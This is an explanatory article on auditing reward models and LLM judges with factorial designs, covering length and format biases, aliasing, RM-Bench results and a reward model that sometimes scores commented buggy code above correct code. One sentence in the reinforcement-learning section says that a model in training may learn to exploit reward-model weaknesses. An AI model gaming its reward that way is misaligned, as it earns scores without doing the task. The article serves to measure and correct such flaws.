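# Factorial and conjoint experiments for auditing reward models and LLM judges

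## Preference models and what an audit of them asks

A preference model is a program that scores the answers of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. There are two common types. A reward model is a neural network that learns from people's comparisons of answers to give each answer a numerical score. A large language model (LLM) judge is a language model that receives written instructions to rate an answer or pick the better of two. Developers use the scores to train and rank language models, so the preferences these scores reflect tend to appear later in the systems the preference model helped to shape. Factorial and conjoint experiments measure those preferences. The experimenter prepares answers in which several attributes, such as correctness, length and format, vary independently, and records how the score changes. Agronomists, psychologists and market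 researchers developed the method decades before reward models existed.

### How a reward model learns its scores

A preference model is trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt. A person picks the better answer in each pair, and the dataset records one as chosen and the other as rejected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset, in which the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, but the training pair doesn't record why. The second answer is more up to date, but it is also longer and more cautious. A network that learned to score longer or more cautious answers higher would fit this pair just as well as one that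 learned to score accurate answers higher.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction. The developer takes an existing language model and attaches a small output layer, which turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number, the score r. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, then connects scores to choices:

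P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here A and B are two answers to the same prompt. If their scores are equal, the probability that A is preferred is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, the probability is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty over all pairs in the dataset. The penalty for each pair is −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), which is large when the rejected answer has the higher score.

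Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula. Add a constant c to every score for a prompt and the difference stays where it was:

(r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B)

Adding a constant to the scores changes neither the predicted choices nor the penalty. Because both answers in a training pair respond to the same prompt, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A reward model could add 5 to every answer about cooking and subtract 3 from every answer about tax law, and it would fit the data exactly as well as before. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary, separately for each prompt. A trained network does produce a particular level for each prompt, and that level may carry information, but the training comparisons don't guarantee that it does. A cooking answer that scores 1.2 is not necessarily better than a tax answer that scores 0.4. An audit should compare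 answers within a prompt, where the constant cancels.

### LLM judges, and where the scores go

An LLM judge works from instructions, so it needs no training on pairs. In the rating form, the judge receives one answer and returns a number, say from 1 to 10. In the pairwise form, it receives a question with two answers and returns a choice. Lambert reprints the pairwise prompt of MT-Bench, an early test of chatbots. Under this prompt, the judge must consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, write a short explanation, and finish with a verdict for the first assistant, the second, or a tie. It must also disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, probably because the designers suspected these could bias the verdict. Whether a judge complies has to be tested.

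Both kinds of scorer have several uses, and the damage a fault does depends on the use. In reinforcement learning, the language model in training writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A run can last thousands of batches or more, so the effect of a small but steady preference for some feature can accumulate. Liu and colleagues warn that the language model may learn to exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving, which is one reason developers penalise it for moving too far from its starting point. Best-of-n selection involves no training. The system generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, so the most a faulty preference can do is make it keep the wrong one. LLM judges also determine the results of automatic leaderboards such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where a judge that prefers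 long answers would favour developers whose models write at length. According to Lambert, many developers now also use judges to produce preference data, and this can pass a judge's preferences on to other models.

### Why average scores do not answer the question

Auditors want to know which attributes of an answer change its score, by how much, and under what conditions. To study length, they might begin by collecting answers from ordinary use, sorting them into long and short, and comparing the average scores. The invented numbers below illustrate this comparison for two imaginary scorers, with 100 long answers and 100 short ones spread over the same prompts.

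| Answers | Number | Score from P | Score from Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 80 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Long, wrong | 20 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Short, correct | 40 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Short, wrong | 60 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| **Average, long** | 100 | **1.6** | **1.6** |
| **Average, short** | 100 | **0.8** | **0.8** |

Scorer P responds only to correctness and scorer Q only to length, yet their averages are identical. Long answers lead by 0.8 with both scorers, with P because more of the long answers are correct and with Q because they are long. A reader who saw only the bottom two rows could not tell the sound scorer from the useless one.

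The problem is easy to fix in this table by comparing long answers with short ones separately among the correct answers and among the wrong ones. This is much harder with real answers. Long answers may also contain more lists and caveats, come from stronger models, or respond to particular sorts of question, and the analyst can adjust only for differences that somebody has recorded. How much this matters will vary from case to case. *RATE* (2024) presents a method in which a language model rewrites answers to change one attribute, and its estimates differed from the simple comparison of averages by enough to matter in practice.

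*The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (Cronbach, 1957) distinguishes correlational research, which studies variation that already exists, from experimental research, which studies only variation the experimenter creates. Correlational research can cover things that no one can manipulate, but experiments support firmer claims about causes. The audits described here are experiments, so their results depend partly on what the experimenter chose to vary and how.

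### Factors, levels and cells

In these experiments, a factor is an attribute that the experimenter varies. A level is one setting of a factor, and a cell is a combination of one level from each factor.

*When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026) contains a compact example. It tests a reward model on 353 short programming problems. One factor is correctness, with the levels correct and buggy, and the other is format, with the levels terse and commented. That makes four cells per problem and 1,412 answers in all. In one problem the correct program computes x to the third power and the buggy one x to the fourth. The commented versions add explanatory text that has no effect on what the program does. For the correct program this takes the length from 91 characters to 361. The reward model gave these scores:

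| | Terse | Commented |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | −0.984 | −0.893 |
| **Buggy** | −1.131 | −0.955 |

The zero point of the scores is arbitrary, so only the differences between them are meaningful, not the fact that all four are negative. Comments raised the score of the correct program by 0.091 and that of the buggy program by 0.176. The bug lowered the score by 0.147 in the terse version but by only 0.062 in the commented version. The commented buggy program therefore scored higher than the terse correct one, and a best-of-n selector choosing between those two would have kept the program that fails its tests.

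Across all 353 problems, with scores compared only within each problem, comments raised the score by an average of 0.083 when the code was correct (95% interval 0.011 to 0.157) and 0.154 when it was buggy (0.078 to 0.228). The audit therefore identifies an attribute (the presence of comments), the size of its effect (around a tenth of a point), and a condition that may matter (whether the code works). The two intervals overlap, though, and the difference between the effects needs its own test. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.154 would raise a response's chance of being preferred from 50% to about 54%, a slight advantage in any single comparison.

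### Where the method came from

The statistical theory grew out of agricultural research at the Rothamsted station in England. Yates (1935), in *Complex Experiments*, explained the reasoning through an imaginary quarrel between two experimenters studying a crop new to their country. One looks for the best variety and the other for the best fertiliser, in separate trials. The fertiliser trials have to use some variety, and after three years the variety experimenter announces that a different one is markedly better. The fertiliser experimenter believes their own results still hold but has no proof. The variety results have the same weakness, because those trials used a level of fertiliser that nobody now intends to recommend. Similarly, an auditor who measures the effect of comments using only correct programs has no proof that it holds for incorrect ones.

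Yates's remedy was to test every variety with every level of fertiliser. The experiment then shows directly whether all varieties respond alike. If they do, it is also efficient, since every plot contributes to both comparisons. Yates called this a factorial design, following the statistician Ronald Fisher. In *The arrangement of field experiments*, Fisher (1926) had already argued against the common advice that a field trial should address one question at a time, and had argued that large, complex experiments are more efficient. The layout was already in use in 1852, when the barley field at Rothamsted had strips of mineral fertiliser running one way and strips of nitrogen fertiliser running across them, so that the plots covered all the combinations. Nobody had assigned the strips at random, however, and Yates pointed out that a gradual change in the soil from one end of the field to the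 other could be mistaken for an effect of nitrogen.

Psychologists adopted the design within a few years. In *Factorial Design in the Determination of Differential Limen Values*, Johnson and Tsao (1944) studied the smallest difference in weight that a person can detect. They combined four rates of increase, seven weights, two sexes, two conditions of sight and two dates, for a total of 224 cells. In 1957 Cronbach described a general shift in experimental psychology from manipulating one variable to manipulating several, and credited Fisher with it.

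The factorial survey, a later development, is closer to the audit of a preference model because respondents judge pieces of text. These texts, called vignettes, briefly describe a hypothetical person, object or situation, and the researcher varies their details by a factorial plan. According to Verneuer-Emre, Eifler and Dülmer (2022), in *Vignette Analysis*, the sociologist Peter Rossi introduced the factorial survey in 1979, following a proposal by Paul Lazarsfeld. Marketing researchers developed almost the same design from a different source. Green (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalls that in a 1971 paper he and Vithala Rao borrowed conjoint measurement from mathematical psychology to find out how buyers weigh a product's attributes against one another. Companies and consultants later applied the method hundreds of times.

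### When the respondent is a model

An experiment on a model can be much longer than a survey of people, who tire, learn as they go and react to the order of the questions. *BiAxisBias* (2026), an audit of bias in language models rather than in scorers, crosses three tasks with two perspectives, two roles and two sentiments, which gives 24 cells. Its files for seven models hold 33,600 responses, an average of 4,800 per model.

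A person who had just read the terse program would recognise the commented version and might guess what the study was about. A reward model scores each text with no memory of the previous one, and so does an LLM judge if the experimenter starts a new conversation for every item. The same model can therefore score all four versions of every problem, which removes differences between respondents from the comparison.

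A preference model's scores or ratings may also be deterministic. A reward model in normal use gives the same text the same score each time, apart from tiny numerical discrepancies. An LLM judge ordinarily picks its words with some randomness, but Lambert notes that a common trick is to set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to 0 to reduce variation in its ratings. A consistent judge can still be a bad one, for example if it always favours the first answer. Field experimenters repeated each treatment on several plots because soil varies. Scoring the same text again with a deterministic model adds no information, so the useful repetition comes from new prompts, which play the role of the plots.

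A survey with a thousand respondents can support conclusions about the population they come from, but the 1,412 scores in the programming audit all come from a single reward model. Their averages describe only that model, however precise they are. A model trained on different comparisons might give more or less weight to comments.

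## Varying attributes independently

The same comparison of averages can tell scorers P and Q apart if the auditor chooses the answers differently. In the invented collection, long answers were correct more often than short ones. Suppose the auditor instead writes 50 answers for each of the four combinations of length and correctness, so that long and short answers are correct equally often. Scorer P then averages 1.0 on both lengths, while scorer Q still averages 1.6 on long answers and 0.8 on short ones.

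In a crossed, or orthogonal, design, each level of a factor occurs equally often with every combination of the other factors' levels, so the factors are uncorrelated across the set of answers.

### Main effects

Write m(long, correct) for the mean score of the long, correct answers, and likewise for the other three cells. The main effect of length is the average of two differences, one among correct answers and one among wrong ones:

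½ {[m(long, correct) − m(short, correct)] + [m(long, wrong) − m(short, wrong)]}

The main effect of correctness uses the same four means, but compares correct and incorrect code with the same comment status. In the programming example above, the main effect of comments is (0.091 + 0.176)/2, or about 0.13.

With k factors of two levels each there are 2^k cells. Code the levels of factor j as x_j = −1 and x_j = +1, and write m(x) for the mean score in the cell with levels x = (x₁, …, x_k). The main effect of factor j is the mean of the cells at its high level minus the mean of the cells at its low level:

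E_j = (1 / 2^(k−1)) Σ x_j m(x)

where the sum runs over all the cells. To see why the other factors drop out, suppose that each factor adds a fixed amount β to the score:

m(x) = μ + ½ (β₁x₁ + … + β_k x_k)

Multiplying both sides by x_j and summing over the cells leaves only the β_j term. The constant μ cancels because x_j is +1 in half of the cells and −1 in the other half. The term for any other factor l cancels because the same is true of the product x_j x_l.

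If the effect of one factor depends on another, E_j is still well defined, but it averages the effect over the levels of the other factors with equal weight on each. The experimenter chooses these weights, and weighting by ordinary use could give a different average. For example, long answers probably have markdown (markup for headings, bold type and lists) more often than short ones in ordinary use.

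### Crossing compared with one change at a time

A crossed design uses more answers to measure each effect than the simpler plan of changing one attribute at a time from a baseline answer. Suppose an auditor can collect 800 independent answers and wants to test length, markdown and confident tone. Changing one attribute at a time requires four groups of 200, the baseline and one for each change, so the auditor measures each effect by comparing 200 answers with 200. The crossed design has eight cells of 100, one for each combination of attributes. To measure the effect of length, the auditor compares the 400 long answers with the 400 short ones, then regroups the same 800 answers to measure markdown and tone.

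If the scores in a cell have variance σ², the variance of an estimated effect is

- one at a time: σ²/200 + σ²/200 = σ²/100
- crossed: σ²/400 + σ²/400 = σ²/200

With three factors and 800 answers, crossing the factors halves the variance of each estimated effect compared with changing one factor at a time from a baseline. The one-at-a-time plan would need 1,600 answers to match it. With k factors and equal groups, the one-at-a-time variance is (k + 1)/2 times the crossed variance, so the ratio is 4 for seven factors. Enlarging the baseline group reduces the ratio slightly. For three factors, it falls from 2 to about 1.87 with 293 baseline answers and 169 in each changed group.

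This arithmetic assumes independent answers. Auditors often write every version for the same prompt, in which case the number of prompts also matters. With 800 answers, they can cover 100 prompts in eight versions or 200 prompts in four. Crossing still halves the noise from individual wordings, but if the effect of length varies a lot from prompt to prompt, the simpler plan with 200 prompts may give the better estimate. The simpler plan also requires fewer versions per prompt. Its more serious weakness, which Yates saw in the fertiliser trials, is that it measures each effect only at the baseline level of the other attributes.

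### Half the cells, and aliasing

Scoring an answer costs little, but writing and checking one can be expensive, so an experimenter may want to use only some of the cells. A half-fraction of the 2×2×2 design keeps four of the eight cells, usually those in which the code for tone equals the product of the codes for length and markdown. The scores below are invented, for a scorer that ignores tone.

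| Length | Markdown | Tone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (−) | No (−) | Confident (+) | 0.0 |
| Long (+) | No (−) | Tentative (−) | 0.2 |
| Short (−) | Yes (+) | Tentative (−) | 0.0 |
| Long (+) | Yes (+) | Confident (+) | 0.6 |

The design gives a wrong estimate for tone, even though any two factors are still uncorrelated. It correctly estimates the effect of length as (0.2 + 0.6)/2 − (0.0 + 0.0)/2 = 0.4 and the effect of markdown as (0.0 + 0.6)/2 − (0.0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. But it estimates the effect of tone as (0.0 + 0.6)/2 − (0.2 + 0.0)/2 = 0.2, when tone has no effect on this scorer.

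The 0.2 comes from an interaction. Length is worth 0.2 in plain text and 0.6 with markdown, a difference of 0.4. In these four cells the tone is confident exactly when length and markdown are both high or both low, so the calculation that should isolate tone also picks up half of that interaction:

estimate for tone = main effect of tone + ½ (interaction of length and markdown) = 0 + 0.2

The design aliases tone with the interaction of length and markdown, length with the interaction of markdown and tone, and markdown with the interaction of length and tone. The last two interactions are zero here, so they don't bias the estimates for length and markdown. An auditor who had picked the other four cells would have estimated the effect of tone as −0.2, an equally spurious penalty for confidence. Averaging the estimates from the two halves, as the full design does, gives zero.

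A half-fraction is safe only when the interactions aliased with the main effects are small by comparison. Three factors are risky because each main effect is aliased with a two-way interaction. With five factors, a half-fraction of 16 cells can alias each main effect only with a four-way interaction, which is usually small.

### Why ordinary comparisons cannot separate quality from verbosity

Aliasing also arises when nobody has designed anything. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, consider a judge that compares existing answers in pairs. Each answer i has an unknown quality θ_i and a fixed verbosity x_i, which is 0 for terse and 1 for elaborated. A natural way to allow for the judge's tastes is to add two terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

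log-odds that the judge prefers a, shown first, to b = θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ

Here c is the judge's taste for verbosity and κ its taste for whichever answer comes first. An analyst fits the model and reports θ as quality with the bias removed. The trouble is that no quantity of comparisons can determine c. Choose any number δ, add it to the quality of every elaborated answer, and subtract it from c:

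(θ_a + δx_a) − (θ_b + δx_b) + (c − δ)(x_a − x_b) = θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b)

Every predicted probability is the same as before. Suppose a judge favours an elaborated answer over a terse one by 1 unit of log-odds. The elaborated answer may be better by 1 and the judge indifferent to verbosity (c = 0), the two answers may be equally good with c = 1, or the elaborated answer may be worse by 1 with c = 2. All three accounts fit the data equally well because the comparisons determine only the sum θ + cx. In experimental design terms, verbosity is aliased with the identity of the answers, because no answer occurs at both levels of verbosity. The paper presents this as a known problem in statistics and psychometrics that people who correct LLM judges have overlooked.

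Software will still return a value for c, because analysts normally add a prior, a mild penalty on large values that makes the solution unique. Xu and colleagues show that this penalty attributes to bias any part of apparent quality that varies with verbosity. That is correct if true quality is unrelated to verbosity, but the comparisons contain no evidence on whether it is.

The remedy is to write the same content at two lengths, so that both versions share one θ, which cancels when the judge compares them. The log-odds in favour of the longer version are c + κ if it comes first and c − κ if it comes second. Averaging the two cancels κ and leaves c.

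Xu and colleagues tested this on four openly available judges. They built pools of 15 contents, each in a terse and an elaborated version, and collected a verdict on every ordered pair, 20,880 verdicts over 24 pools. They then analysed the same verdicts twice, once with a separate quality for every version and once with a shared quality for the two versions of each content. To measure the evidence about c, they fixed c at a series of values, refitted everything else each time, and recorded how well the model could still fit the data. With separate qualities, changing c made no difference to the fit in any pool. In a further set of 48 pools they varied the number of contents:

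| Contents in the pool | 8 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about c, separate qualities (nats) | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Evidence about c, shared qualities (nats) | 10.8 | 30.8 | 75.3 | 172.7 |

A nat is a unit of log-likelihood. A range of 10.8 nats means that the data are about 49,000 times as probable under the best value of c examined as under the worst. The largest pools contain 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest, but without the shared quality the extra comparisons add no information about c.

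Sharing θ assumes that elaboration does not change quality. This is reasonable in this experiment because the added clauses sounded authoritative but had no content. The assumption would fail if the longer version explained something the shorter one left out. The effect of length also depends on the kind of text added. In a separate test with answers of equal quality, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated answer every time but penalised padding with obvious filler.

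The order term κ does not have this problem, because the experimenter can show the same pair in both orders. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition, which is weaker than showing a pair in both orders. If a judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, the qualities cancel around the loop and leave three times the order effect, although no pair has appeared in both orders.

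### Adjusting for length and style afterwards

Leaderboards seldom have two versions of the same content, so their operators adjust statistically. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for a leaderboard on which a GPT-4 judge compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. They fitted a logistic regression in which the log-odds that model m beats baseline b are

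(θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x

The first term represents the model's general strength, and the last accounts for the difficulty of the instruction x. The tanh function levels off, so each extra unit of length has less effect. Setting the length difference to zero and recalculating the predictions gives the length-controlled win rate.

Dubois and colleagues then asked each model for concise, ordinary and detailed answers. Before the adjustment for length, one GPT-4 version's win rate ranged from 22.9% with concise answers to 64.3% with detailed ones. After the adjustment, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%, so much of the advantage of long answers was gone. The remaining gap is hard to interpret, because a model asked to be concise may leave out things that matter, in which case its answers should lose. The adjustment also raised the ranking's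 correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

Chatbot Arena introduced a similar adjustment in August 2024, described in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang. It added differences in length, headings, bold type and lists to the regression that ranks the models. Length had by far the largest coefficient. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Chatbot Arena's voters are people, but the statistical problem is the same with an LLM judge. According to the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), Scale AI's SEAL Showdown leaderboard also adjusts for length, markdown and loading time.

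These regressions avoid the exact deadlock that Xu and colleagues describe, because they estimate one strength for each model instead of one quality for each answer. A model's answers vary in length, and the regression uses that variation. It assumes that, once the terms in the equation are accounted for, a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones. If they are better, the regression treats part of their quality as a reward for length. Li and colleagues give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which may make an answer both longer and more accurate but has no term in the regression. They called their analysis "still observational" and planned randomised trials. Arena's *sentiment control*, a later extension, came with the same warning. The regression must also capture the shape of each effect correctly, such as how quickly the benefit of length levels off.

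A crossed design needs neither assumption. The experimenter sets the length, so length is unrelated to reasoning, accuracy and every other feature of the content, measured or not. Because the cells differ by known steps, the experimenter can compare their means without a formula for the curve. The design does require a rewrite that changes only length, which is difficult to produce.

Correcting for verbosity assumes that verbosity is independent of quality, and the correction can make rankings worse when longer answers tend to be better. Xu and colleagues made the assumption hold by assigning verbosity independently of quality. They asked fifteen LLM judges to compare answers in pools of 30, each containing five fully correct ones. For five inexpensive judges, the correction raised the share of correct answers that the judge ranked in its top five by 0.20 to 0.32. With Llama-3.1-8B, the share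 rose from 0.50 to 0.82. The strongest judges already ranked all five correct answers in their top five without the correction, though several were tested on only one to three pools. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, longer summaries tend to be better, and the same correction lowered the share from 0.52 to 0.43. In simulations, the correction became harmful once the correlation between quality and verbosity passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up. An auditor who can't rewrite the answers can at least check the correction against a small set of trusted comparisons before using it.

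### RM-Bench: correctness crossed with three styles

The best-known crossed test of reward models is a benchmark, which Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, built from 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer (in the safety prompts, an appropriate and an inappropriate one), and each of those comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with markdown. That makes six answers per prompt. The benchmark pairs every correct answer with every incorrect one and records how often the reward model scores the correct one higher. The nine pairings fall into three groups:

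| Style of the correct answer | Against concise | Against detailed, plain | Against detailed, markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed, plain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed, markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Correctness and style are fully crossed, but length and markdown are not, because there is no concise answer with markdown. The benchmark can therefore measure the effect of markdown on detailed answers and of length on plain ones, but not whether the two interact. The difference in length between styles also varies by domain. In the chat prompts, the correct answers average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) when concise and 351 when detailed, compared with 503 and 628 in code. In safety, the markdown versions average 385 tokens and the plain ones 172, so comparing them to test the effect of markdown also largely tests the effect of length.

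Suppose correctness adds g to an answer's score and the more elaborate style adds s. The correct answer then wins an easy pairing when g + s is positive, a normal one when g is positive, and a hard one when g − s is positive. Accuracy on hard pairings falls below the 50% expected from random guessing when s is larger than g in most of them. Even a modest s can cause this if g is tiny. In an example from the paper, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" wrongly substituted for "superposition". A longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66.

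The accuracies below are percentages from the original paper and two others. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a family of reward models trained on 26 million selected comparisons. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), Wang, Donoway and Murfet gave some training pairs more weight than others to reduce the preference for style.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
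| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024) | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, best version (2025) | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training (2026) | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training (2026) | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 |

The top model of 2024 did worse than chance on hard pairs. SOLAR shows the opposite pattern, slightly favoring the plainer answer. By 2025 the best reward model had nearly closed the gap, and LLM judges have improved too. In the comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026), GPT-4o averages 73.1 and the paper's own system, built on Qwen3.5-27B, averages 91.5. The problem persists in models trained on older data, such as the ordinary Gemma model.

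The two Gemma rows show why the separate columns are useful. Reweighting raised the hard score by 14 points and lowered the easy score by the same amount, while the normal score barely changed. The model became much less biased towards style but no better at recognising errors. These changes are not visible in the average, which fell by half a point. Skywork-Reward-V2 improved differently, since its normal score is also far higher.

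A reward model could get a high hard score on RM-Bench and still push a language model in training towards headings and lists whenever the content is equally good. If g is large enough, the correct answer wins even when s is substantial, and the benchmark never compares two correct answers in different styles. Auditors could measure this style preference directly, as a main effect, by averaging the six scores per prompt within each style instead of counting wins.

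### Factors that belong to the judge

An experimenter can also vary the conditions under which a judge works while keeping the answers fixed. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, used 166 answers from RAGTruth, a collection of answers that language models wrote from source passages and people annotated for errors. The 16 conditions combined four two-level factors: whether the judge saw the user's question, whether it saw the source passages, whether it received a typed list of requirements defining what counts as a defect, and whether it was an LLM or a small program that checks whether each claim follows from a text. Every answer went through all 16 conditions unchanged, so the differences between conditions cannot come from the answers.

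Showing the LLM judge the source raised the share of marked errors it found by 0.322. Showing it the requirements reduced false alarms by 3.59 per error-free answer. Showing it the question improved neither figure. These figures are Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order of adding the factors. With three factors, a Shapley value differs from a main effect only if there is a three-way interaction.

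The gain of 0.322 is uncertain because a small language model decided whether each complaint matched a marked error, and on a larger sample from the same collection, the benefit of showing the source disappeared under a stricter rule based on quoted text. Showing the source also gives the judge a good deal of extra text along with the relevant evidence, so the effect could come from either. In another experiment on RAGTruth, Kumar and colleagues added a third level, a passage of similar length that belonged to a different answer. The judge found 0.607 of the errors with no passage, 0.761 with the wrong passage and 0.923 with the right one. False alarms per error-free answer were 12.4, 20.9 and 7.5, respectively. The wrong passage made the judge complain more, and some of the extra complaints matched real errors by chance.

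Kumar and colleagues recorded a prediction about all four factors before running the experiment, and it failed. They calculated the 0.322 figure afterwards, for the LLM judge alone. Across the judge and the checking program together, the source contributed only 0.105 to finding errors. Without a source, the checking program marks every claim as unsupported, so it flags every error but also raises 9.45 false alarms per error-free answer. Giving it the source therefore cannot increase the share of errors it finds. Because the 0.105 figure combines this program with a judge that the source does help, it doesn't describe the effect on either one.

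## When the effect of one attribute depends on another

Two factors interact when the effect of one changes with the level of the other. In the RAGTruth experiment, for example, showing the source helped the LLM judge find errors but could not help the checking program.

### A difference of differences

With two factors of two levels each, the interaction is the effect of one factor at the high level of the other, minus its effect at the low level. For comments and correctness in a program, with m for the mean score of a cell,

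I = [m(correct, commented) − m(correct, terse)] − [m(buggy, commented) − m(buggy, terse)]

In the cubing program described earlier, comments added 0.091 to the correct version and 0.176 to the buggy one, so I = 0.091 − 0.176 = −0.085. Starting from correctness gives the same number. Being correct was worth 0.147 in the terse version and 0.062 in the commented one, and 0.062 − 0.147 = −0.085. The two calculations must agree because both rearrange the same four terms:

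I = m(correct, commented) − m(correct, terse) − m(buggy, commented) + m(buggy, terse)

"Comments raise scores more for buggy code than for correct code" and "correctness raises scores less when code has comments" are therefore the same finding, and the scores can't show which factor modifies the other.

In the last formula, the two commented cells have opposite signs, so adding any fixed amount to the score of every commented program leaves I unchanged. The same is true of adding a fixed amount to the score of every correct program.

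In a regression, the interaction coefficient equals I if the levels are coded 0 and 1, and a quarter of I if they are coded −1 and +1. With 0/1 coding, the coefficient on comments is their effect when correctness is coded 0, which readers often mistake for the main effect.

Interactions are harder to measure than main effects. With n independent answers per cell and variance σ² within cells, the estimate of a main effect has variance σ²/n and that of an interaction has variance 4σ²/n, so measuring an interaction with the same precision takes four times as many answers. A plan that changes one attribute at a time can't measure interactions, because it never changes two together. *BiAxisBias* used such a plan for its main tests and had to return to a full grid to look for interactions. The largest was between task and sentiment, and its size differed sixfold across the seven models.

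### Correlated factors and separate biases

Correlation between factors depends on which answers are in the set, while interaction depends on how the scorer responds to them. For the invented scorer P, correctness was worth 2.0 at either length, so length and correctness did not interact. They were still correlated, because long answers were correct more often than short ones. In a crossed design the factors are uncorrelated, but they can still interact.

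Nor do two biases in the same scorer amount to an interaction. Suppose a scorer adds 0.3 for length and 0.2 for markdown. If a long answer with markdown gains 0.5, the biases simply add up and the interaction is zero. There is an interaction only if the combination gains more or less than 0.5. (The scale on which a scorer reports can also produce one, for example when ratings near the top have no room to rise.)

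### Comments and correctness in 353 programs

The audit in *When Residualization Helps an Audit* used short Python exercises from the MBPP collection and a reward model that the OpenAssistant project built in 2023 on DeBERTa, a small language model. A script created each buggy program by making one change to the reference solution, such as swapping plus for minus. It kept the result only if the program compiled and failed the problem's unit tests, which are short checks of a program's output. The commented versions add inline comments and a docstring, a description at the start of a function. The researchers reran the tests on these versions, so "correct" means that a program passes its tests, with or without comments.

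The first attempt accidentally correlated correctness with formatting. The script that inserted the bugs also tidied the code's layout, while the correct programs kept their original layout. A classifier given only the formatting could therefore identify buggy programs better than chance. Passing every program through the same tidying step fixed this.

The average results are below, with the terse buggy program set to zero because only differences are meaningful.

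| | Terse | Commented | Effect of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 0.158 | 0.241 | 0.083 |
| **Buggy** | 0 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| **Effect of correctness** | 0.158 | 0.087 | **−0.071** |

The interaction is −0.071 whether one subtracts down the last column or along the bottom row. It is unlikely to be just noise, even though the 95% intervals for the two comment effects overlap, as noted earlier. The intervals for the two correctness effects, 0.128 to 0.187 for terse code and 0.069 to 0.106 for commented code, don't overlap. The effect of comments varies widely between problems, which makes each comment effect imprecise. But it tends to be similar for the correct and buggy versions of the same problem, so most of this variation cancels when one comment effect is subtracted from the other. Even on the least favourable assumption about how the errors in the two correctness effects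 are related, the interval for the interaction runs from about −0.12 to −0.02.

Comments and correctness have almost equal main effects, both about 0.12. Compared with a terse buggy program, a terse correct one scores 0.158 higher on average and a commented buggy one scores 0.154 higher. The terse correct program therefore leads the commented buggy one by only 0.004, and it scored higher in 50.7% of problems (45.3% to 55.5%). A commented correct program leads a terse buggy one by 0.241 on average and scored higher in 61.5% of problems. When both programs had the same format, the correct one scored higher 75.2% of the time.

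Comments raise the average score, but adding them to the correct program alone reduces its share of wins from about 75% to 61.5%, again because their effect varies between problems. The width of the intervals implies that this effect has a standard deviation of about 0.7 across problems, several times its average, so comments must lower the score in many of them. Whichever program has the comments, the noise from the difference in format is larger than the signal from correctness.

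The interaction matters when an auditor predicts the score of a combination from separate tests of each attribute. Adding comments to terse correct code raises its score by 0.083, and introducing a bug instead lowers it by 0.158. The auditor would therefore expect a commented buggy program to score 0.075 below the terse correct one. It actually scores 0.004 below, and the 0.071 difference is the interaction. The interaction could also matter in training. If a language model learned to comment all its code, correctness would add 0.087 to the score instead of 0.158, making the incentive to write working programs 45% weaker.

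### What residualisation removed

Residualisation subtracts from each score the part that a regression can predict from surface features:

adjusted score = s − g(φ)

Here s is the original score, φ is a list of nine format features, including the number of characters and comments and whether there is a docstring, and g is a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. The researchers adjusted the scores for each problem with a regression fitted to other problems.

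| | Original | Residualised |
|---|---|---|
| Comments, correct code | 0.083 | −0.041 |
| Comments, buggy code | 0.154 | 0.035 |
| Correctness, terse code | 0.158 | 0.160 |
| Correctness, commented code | 0.087 | 0.084 |
| **Interaction** | −0.071 | −0.076 |

Both comment effects fell by about 0.12, and their intervals now include zero. The intervals also include effects of about 0.1 in size, so the paper claims that the correction weakened the format effect, not that it eliminated it.

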